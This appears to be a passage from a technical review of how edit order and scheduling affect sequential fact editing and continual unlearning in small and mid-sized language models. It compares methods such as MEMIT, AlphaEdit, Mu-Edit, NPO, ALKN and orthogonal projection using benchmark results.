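In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested whether the order of edits matters using AI Engram, a closed-form method that calculates the part of the weights specific to a concept and subtracts some of it. Kwon and colleagues, who developed the method, had hypothesised that combined edits reach the same state regardless of their order.

Schessl removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders, recalculating the second removal on the model that the first had changed. Schessl did the same for the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python. Each weight gap below is the distance between the two final models' weights, divided by the size of the combined edit. Each loss change is the largest among the six facts tested, in nats per answer token.

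| Model | Weight gap, related pair | Weight gap, distant pair | Loss change, related pair | Loss change, distant pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.58 | 5.65 | 1.63 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0.91 | 0.47 | 2.48 | 1.15 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.68 | 9.57 | 5.99 |

The largest change in Qwen3-0.6B was to a fact about the Colosseum. Its loss was 0.85 nats after the removals in one order and 6.50 in the other. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 43 percent and 0.15 percent for each token of the correct answer, so the model could still use the fact in the first case but had effectively lost it in the second. Recency can't explain the difference, because neither removal targeted this fact.

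The related pair had the larger order effect in all three models, as expected from the formula. But Schessl tested only one related pair and one distant pair, so the difference could come from something else about Python or the Louvre. The study used one editing strength, one test prompt per fact, and models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that large order effects can occur with this editor, but not that they are common in larger models.

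Much of the order effect seems to come from recalculating each removal on the already edited model. Schessl also calculated three removals on the original model and applied their sum, which is the same in any order. The result differed from the recalculated sequence by 61 to 71 percent of the total edit's size. As removals accumulated, the inputs to the edited layers drifted further from their original values for every remaining fact, so each new calculation started from different data.

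Later removals could partly restore a fact that an earlier one had erased. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, removing the Eiffel Tower fact raised its loss from 0.05 to 8.91 nats, but then removing the facts about the Colosseum and insulin lowered it to 4.85. The fact was still far from fully restored, since that loss corresponds to a probability below 1 percent per token.

### The same 1,000 edits in a different order

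Researchers often repeat an experiment with several random seeds to see how much the results vary. Anand points out that changing the seed of a deterministic editor, such as MEMIT or AlphaEdit, has no effect unless it also changes the order of the edits. If the order stays the same, repeated runs produce identical models, which can make the method look perfectly reproducible when the researcher has tested only one order.

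Anand used each seed to shuffle the same 1,000 CounterFact edits into a different order. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the order made little difference to how much the edits damaged the model's judgement of evidence. The error measure, AURC, rose by 0.102 and 0.107 in two orders with MEMIT, and by 0.104 to 0.124 in three orders with aggressive LoRA. On Mistral-7B, gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three orders, so the largest rise was more than three times the smallest. All the test questions concerned unedited facts, so better retention of later edits doesn't explain this spread. Three orders are too few to estimate the typical damage, but even the smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from random noise.

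The general scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were much less stable for AlphaEdit than for the other editors:

| Editor | MMLU in three orders (percent) | Perplexity in the same orders |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 60.5, 61.0, 57.3 | 11.5, 11.3, 11.1 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.0, 62.5, 60.0 | 39.2, 39.9, 33.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5, 24.5, 51.8 | 30.7, 1,766, 15.3 |

With AlphaEdit, two of the three orders left the model performing at chance, and the third left it damaged but usable. AlphaEdit's sequential updates match a single joint batch only if the keys and targets stay fixed, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that earlier edits changed them.

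Shuffling also changes which edits share a batch. Anand ran MEMIT in batches of 100, so the small differences between its orderings may come partly from batch membership. A cleaner test would keep each batch intact and shuffle only the order of the batches. Gentle LoRA made one edit at a time, so this problem doesn't affect the Mistral result.

Such large order effects also make comparisons based on one order unreliable. In Anand's single runs of AlphaEdit, MMLU was 22.8 percent with batches of 50 and 57.5 percent with batches of 200. Reordering alone moved the score by 27 points at the standard batch size, so the order of the edits could account for much of that difference.

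An operator could try several orders and keep the best model, though each order requires a full editing run and evaluation. Choosing the best of Anand's three AlphaEdit runs would have avoided collapse, but that model still scored 11 points below the unedited one. Anand's results don't show how to predict which order will do best.

### Ordering whole tasks

An order may be easier to plan when the edits fall into distinct tasks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, edited Llama-3-8B on five tasks in turn, with 500 examples each. The tasks included English facts, Chinese-language knowledge and sentiment classification. To predict which tasks would interfere, the researchers defined a conflict index:

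$$C(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\dim(N_i \cap N_j)}{\min(\dim N_i,\ \dim N_j)}$$

N_i is the set of free directions for task i, meaning the input directions that an editor can use without disturbing a sample of the task's keys. If two tasks have 1,000 and 1,200 free directions and share 700 of them, the index is 0.3. The planned order minimises the sum of this index over consecutive tasks.

Changing from the default to the planned order raised AlphaEdit's final edit success on ZsRE from 30.1 to 55.1 percent, and on Chinese-language knowledge from 28.7 to 66.2 percent. The paper calls this measure specificity, a word that other papers use for locality. Scores on the other three tasks also rose, two of them by less than two points. If the new order had only moved the benefit of being edited last from one task to another, at least one task's score should have fallen. The results therefore suggest that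 recency was not the only reason the order mattered.

The editing method mattered more than the order of the edits. Liang and colleagues' own method, Mu-Edit, protects the sampled keys of two earlier tasks at each step and relaxes that protection when tasks conflict strongly. In the default order it scored 82.0 percent on ZsRE, well above AlphaEdit's score in the planned order. Using the planned order raised Mu-Edit's score to 88.5 percent.

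The researchers then compared 50 random orders of seven tasks with two kinds of planning. These are Mu-Edit's scores on five of the tasks, in percent:

| Task | Random orders | Greedy | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 78.7–88.2 | 87.1 | 88.3 |
| Chinese-language knowledge | 77.3–84.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Question answering | 69.2–74.3 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Sentiment | 84.0–88.2 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Code questions | 33.7–41.2 | 40.0 | 41.4 |

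The paper labels the intervals for random orders as 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean, but that label seems wrong. On ZsRE, it would imply a standard deviation of about 17 points between orders, and many random orders would then probably beat the one reported as best. The intervals look more like the range that most orders fell into. If so, exhaustive planning gained about 5 points on ZsRE over the middle of the range, and a lucky random order could do nearly as well.

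Exhaustive planning compares every possible order by its total conflict, without running the edits. For ten tasks, this took 5,503 minutes, or nearly four days, compared with 23 seconds for the greedy method. Both methods also needed 323 minutes to calculate the conflicts. The greedy method is the only practical choice for long lists, and its scores were within 1.4 points of the exhaustive ones on all seven tasks.

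However, the greedy method doesn't change the order in which the model receives the edits. When a new task arrives, the method inserts it into a list next to tasks that it conflicts with little. Its place in the list determines which earlier tasks the next update protects, while the edits already in the weights stay there. The method is therefore useful when requests arrive over time, but its success isn't evidence about the order of the edits themselves.

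#### Predicting the better order

Sweeney used the formula for two gradient steps to predict which of two fine-tuning datasets should come first to minimize loss on a third dataset. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right about 98 percent of the time for instruction tuning, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 20 steps each, accuracy fell to 73 percent. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on Llama, accuracy was 81.5 percent at 20 steps and 65.3 percent at 50.

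Predicting the better order took less compute than trying both orders from about three steps per dataset. The prediction therefore saves the most compute on long runs, where it is least reliable. Sweeney also measured the loss on a chosen target, so an order that does well on this measure might still overwrite earlier edits.

General rules for ordering tasks conflict. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that placing similar tasks close together reduced forgetting, which agrees with Mu-Edit's approach. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) found that moving between dissimilar tasks helped. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) recommends ordering tasks from least to most typical. These studies used different models and assumptions, and none of the rules is a safe default for factual edits.

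### Edits that depend on each other

The case for a particular order is clearer when one edit builds on another. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The model should then also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The method uses MEMIT first to write the main edit and then to write related statements, such as that the spouse of the United Kingdom's prime minister is Akshata Murty.

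They compared this sequence with calculating both sets of edits together, using GPT-J and 3,000 questions that require combining several facts. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Direct answers | Answers with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, main edits only | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| Main and related edits together | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Main edits first, then related edits | 14.5 | 17.0 |

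Markowitz and colleagues suggest that when MEMIT calculates all the edits together, the model still connects the prime minister with Johnson, so the second edit may change Johnson's spouse instead. Calculating the second edit after applying the first avoids this. Such recalculation made the landmark removals depend on their order, but it is useful here.

The gain was about two points for direct answers and four for answers with reasoning, and it required only a second round of MEMIT. But the researchers made the edits for one question at a time, so they didn't test whether the gain lasts over a long sequence of edits. They also didn't try making the related edits first, which would show whether the order matters or whether any two-round schedule would beat a joint batch.

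## Unlearning requests handled together or in turn

Unlike a factual edit, a deletion request usually has no fixed target, only a forget set of text that the model should stop reproducing. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the ideal result as the model that retraining without that text would produce. Retraining for every request takes too much computation, so most methods push the outputs away from the forget set and protect a retain set, a sample of material that the model should keep.

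### Two unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a prompt x and forget text y, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives the text. This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling forever. The push also gets stronger as forgetting proceeds. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the gradient at that token's raw score is 1 − p, so it is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.5 at a probability of 0.5.

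Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this down by comparing the model with a reference copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log(1 + r^\beta)$$

Here r is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference copy, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and a 20-token answer, the factor is 0.4 once every token has half its original probability.

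Both methods usually add a retain loss, multiplied by λ. This is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty on changes to the model's predictions on that set.

NPO uses a factor that shrinks updates on text as the model forgets it. If the operator uses the current model as the reference for each new request, this factor returns to 1, even for text that earlier requests have partly erased. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this.

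### Cascading degradation

Deletion requests often resemble each other. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, which researchers first teach to a model by fine-tuning. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, used NPO with a retain loss to remove five groups of these authors in turn. The model's probability for each later group's answers had already dropped substantially before that group's turn.

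Wuerkaixi and colleagues argue that running the same procedure on text the model has already partly forgotten removes too much and damages other abilities. They call this cascading degradation, as distinct from damage that adds up from one request to the next. For gradient ascent on a simple logistic model, they prove that unlearning a related dataset first makes the weights move further during the second request, given the same number of steps. This happens because the gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, and this factor is larger when p has already fallen.

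In their tests on Phi-1.5, a small language model, later requests generally did more damage than earlier ones. The researchers combined several scores on retained material into one measure of utility, which was 0.524 before unlearning. Under NPO with a retain loss, the five requests reduced it by 0.041, 0.035, 0.066, 0.073 and 0.125, leaving 0.184. The researchers had halved the learning rate after every request, so larger training steps can't explain the increase. The model forgot each group to a fairly similar degree. ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's text and the correct answer, fell from over 0.96 to between 0.32 and 0.39 for each group.

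### The same requests on three schedules

Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared three ways of handling the same requests. Continual unlearning applies each request to the model left by the previous one. Independent unlearning applies each request to a fresh copy of the original model. Joint unlearning starts from the original model and removes the text covered by all requests so far at once.

A method can look safe because it forgets little, so the researchers tuned the learning rates until the schedules reached similar ROUGE scores on the forget data. With forgetting matched this way, a request reduced utility more in the continual sequence than on a fresh copy of the model, and the gap grew with later requests. As the number of requests rose, utility declined mildly under joint unlearning and steeply under continual unlearning.

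This is good evidence that the schedule itself does harm, but it doesn't show that cascading degradation is the cause. Suppose the loss on retained material grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. A first step of length 1 then raises the loss by 1, and an identical second step raises it by 3, because the total goes from 1 to 4. Repeated requests in similar directions would therefore do more damage each time, even if no later step were larger than the first.

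The proof also compares schedules after equal numbers of steps, not at equal levels of forgetting. If the operator stopped at the same level of forgetting, text that was already half-forgotten should need less change. Cascading degradation could still explain the result if ROUGE stopped falling while the probability of the answers kept dropping, because the matched ROUGE scores would then not reflect some of the excess unlearning. Matching the schedules on probability as well as ROUGE would test this.

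### From four requests to 300

Most tests of continual unlearning use fewer than ten requests. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used up to 300, each to remove one synthetic text containing personal information, imitation copyrighted material or harmful claims. With gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both the forget and retain sets fell rapidly within 25 requests. Removing the material in a single operation had little effect on the retain set.

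Their main scores compare each edited model with one fine-tuned only on the retained texts. A score of 1 means that the two perform alike, and a collapsed model scores zero on forgetting as well as on retention, so deleting everything earns no credit. On Llama-3-8B, the retention scores and final MMLU accuracy were:

| Method | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | MMLU after 300 (percent) |
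|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO, penalty on retain set | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6 |

The comparison model scored 66.0 percent on MMLU. Plain NPO lost nearly all its retention score but much less of its MMLU accuracy, so the damage was worst on material close to the forget set. Gradient ascent with a retain loss nearly collapsed by 60 requests and then partly recovered, which suggests that continued training on retained texts can repair some of the damage. The results also depended on the model. On Qwen3-14B, plain gradient ascent still had a retention score of 0.68 after 60 requests but fell to zero by 180.

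Xu and colleagues designed FIT to reduce these losses. It skips passages that repeat earlier requests, unless removing a passage noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. It chooses a gentler objective when the loss is very sensitive to the request's text, and it updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. The choice of objective mattered most. Without it, the retention score after 300 requests was 0.07, and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 57.0 to 14.1 percent.

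Damage can also be substantial in a short sequence. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran four requests from MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. They used SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model, alone and with CLReg, a loss term that separates the internal vectors of forget and retain texts:

| Measure and method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
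|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Retained knowledge, with CLReg | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forgetting, with CLReg | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

Over the four requests, retained knowledge fell by 37 percent under SimNPO, but forgetting became much deeper. The two large drops in retained knowledge came exactly when the forgetting score jumped, so some of the loss may result from stronger forgetting rather than from repetition. With CLReg, the model retained more knowledge but forgot less, and the combined scores after four requests were close, at 0.489 with CLReg and 0.460 without it.

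Testing only the first request would also have missed a serious failure with a weaker CLReg term. Retained knowledge was 0.473 after that request, almost the same as under SimNPO alone, but fell to 0.103 by the third.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Starting again, or waiting

The most direct remedy is to repeat joint unlearning whenever a request arrives. The matched comparison supports this schedule, but the operator must keep the original weights and all the forget data, including text that people have asked the operator to delete. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider this schedule unrealistic outside experiments.

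As with factual edits, collecting unlearning requests into rounds reduces repeated work. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, assume that operators will buffer requests because updating a model for each one is impractical. Even if operators don't start again from the original model each round, buffering means fewer sequential updates. The drawback is delay, which matters more for deletions than for most factual corrections. Ren and colleagues point out that European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. Until the next round, the model can still reproduce the data someone has asked to have erased.

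#### Localised updates

The method that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose, ALKN, first trains a copy of the model to know the forget text better, then subtracts part of the resulting weight change from the model. It changes this basic recipe, known as a task vector, in three ways:

- Text that the model has partly forgotten gets less weight in training. A token with a probability near 1 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a weight below 0.01.
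- A mask narrows training from all the weights to 30 percent of them. It favours weights that earlier requests left alone and where unlearning doesn't conflict with retention.
- Weights that earlier requests changed heavily get a lower learning rate.

After five requests on Phi-1.5, utility was 0.453 with ALKN and 0.184 with NPO plus a retain loss. The two methods had nearly the same ROUGE on the fifth group. When ALKN did not reduce the weight of partly forgotten text, utility fell to 0.335 and forgetting became deeper, as we would expect if the procedure was removing too much.

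Results for ALKN differ widely between studies. Xu and colleagues measured a retention score of 0.62 and 62.2 percent on MMLU after 300 requests to Llama-3-8B. But Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, found that ALKN's utility on TOFU fell from 0.534 after one request to 0.004 after five on Llama-3.2-1B. They had tuned every method for the best trade-off. The two studies used different models, requests and settings, so it isn't clear which difference caused the collapse.

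ALKN also needs a lot of GPU memory, about 141 GB in tests by Xu and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 82 GB for gradient ascent and 42 GB for FIT.

#### Orthogonal projection

Changing different weights for each request doesn't guarantee that the requests stay separate, because every input passes through the whole network. Belieni and colleagues instead restrict which inputs an update can affect. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), records the main directions of the vectors that enter each layer when the model processes a forget set. If the columns of V hold the directions from earlier requests, COP replaces the gradient G of the next request with

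$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

An update along this gradient leaves the layer's output unchanged for any input made up of the stored directions. AlphaEdit's null-space projection uses the same algebra to protect ordinary knowledge, whereas COP uses it to keep forgetting at the level that earlier requests reached. This stops later requests from further suppressing text the model has already forgotten, and stops the retain loss from restoring it.

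Belieni and colleagues made five TOFU requests, each covering two authors, to Llama-3.2-1B. Its utility before unlearning was 0.599. The final ROUGE score covers the forget data from all five requests:

| Objective | Utility after 1 request | Utility after 5 | ROUGE after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.17 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.32 |
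| NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.532 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.37 |
| Training to refuse | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.02 |
| Refusal with COP | 0.499 | 0.465 | 0.10 |

The gains for gradient ascent and refusal training are large, but those methods also forgot less with COP. NPO and SimNPO provide a fairer test because forgetting was nearly equal with and without COP, which improved their final utility by 0.036 and 0.054. These gains are modest and come from a single run, but the benefit grew over the sequence, as expected if COP reduces interference between requests.

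Each projected update leaves fewer free directions for later ones. COP could store up to 256 directions per layer for each request, and most matrices in Llama-3.2-1B take inputs of 2,048 numbers. Eight requests that each stored the maximum would leave those matrices with no free directions. Storing fewer directions per request would allow more requests but weaken the protection. The guarantee was already only approximate in these tests, because the optimiser altered the updates after projection and some weights had no projection.

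#### Rules instead of weight changes

ICCU, the method of Pan and Wang, handles unlearning requests without changing the model's weights. It groups the forget texts by topic, has a language model write a refusal rule for each group, and then discards the texts. ICCU checks whether each incoming question is close to any stored topic. If so, a language model uses the relevant rules to decide whether to refuse.

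Pan and Wang applied ICCU to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, adding the three subjects in turn. With Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 94 to 96 percent of questions on these subjects and 3.3 percent of MMLU questions. The weights can't deteriorate, and an operator can reverse an unlearning request by deleting its rules.

However, the model still contains everything it learned. Ren and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, and suggest that it may be enough to block harmful answers but not to satisfy laws that require deletion. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the rules. The filter also adds computation for every question, including a second call to a language model in one version.

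### Can later requests bring forgotten text back?

Later unlearning requests could restore material that earlier ones removed, because their retain losses train the model in the ordinary way and an unlearned model can relearn quickly. Tang and Khanna used SimNPO to remove a set of TOFU answers from Llama-3.2-3B, then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of them. Within 32 steps, the average probability of all the removed answers had recovered 53 percent of what it had lost. The knowledge was therefore still recoverable, but the experiment doesn't show that later requests would recover it, since a normal sequence of requests wouldn't train on the forget data.

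In a closer test, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models after unlearning, using retained texts, unrelated texts or a mixture. FIT held up best after training on the mixture and after the weights were compressed to four bits, but other methods did as well or better in some of the remaining tests. These tests were separate attacks, not further deletion requests.

The COP experiments offer some direct evidence against large-scale revival. After each request, Belieni and colleagues measured ROUGE on the forget data from all requests so far. Across three sets of tests and every method, the score never rose by more than 0.03 from one request to the next. But an average can hide a change in one request's data. By the fifth request, the score on the first request's data could rise by 0.15 and raise the average by only about 0.03. Collapse also lowers ROUGE, so a badly damaged model can't show revival.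 A better test would score the first request's data separately after each later request and check that the model still answers retained questions.

The effect of order is even less certain. Belieni and colleagues gave every method the requests in the same order, and Xu and colleagues fixed their sequences in advance, so neither measured it. The landmark removals in small models showed that order can matter when a method recalculates each removal on the edited weights. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that removing a Harry Potter book after a set of news articles did less damage than removing one book after another. Alternating unrelated requests might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test the same requests in different orders.

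Two designs avoid the problem. ICCU produces the same final set of rules whatever order the requests arrive in. An operator could also calculate every task vector on the original model and subtract their sum, although this would subtract the part shared by related requests more than once.

### Similarities to fact editing

In unlearning, as in fact editing, handling requests together does less harm than applying them in sequence, and performance on related material declines before general ability does. Overlapping representations are a likely reason in both cases. Methods that account for earlier requests also help in both unlearning and MEMIT-style editing.

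The unlearning objective causes other problems. When two factual edits agree, the first reduces the residual that the second must correct, but under gradient ascent an earlier related request makes the next gradient larger. Gradient ascent also has no finite joint solution for a sequential rule to reproduce, unlike MEMIT, so the result depends on when the operator stops.

Overwriting is less prominent in these results. Two factual edits can require different outputs for similar inputs, while deletion requests mostly shift probabilities in the same direction. Damage is therefore easy to mistake for success, because a model that can no longer answer anything will also appear to have forgotten the targeted material.

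The lack of a fixed target can't explain every collapse, however. Refusal training has a fixed target, answers such as "I don't know", yet the utility of Llama-3.2-1B still fell from 0.599 to 0.037 over five requests, probably because the model learned to refuse questions about authors it was supposed to remember.
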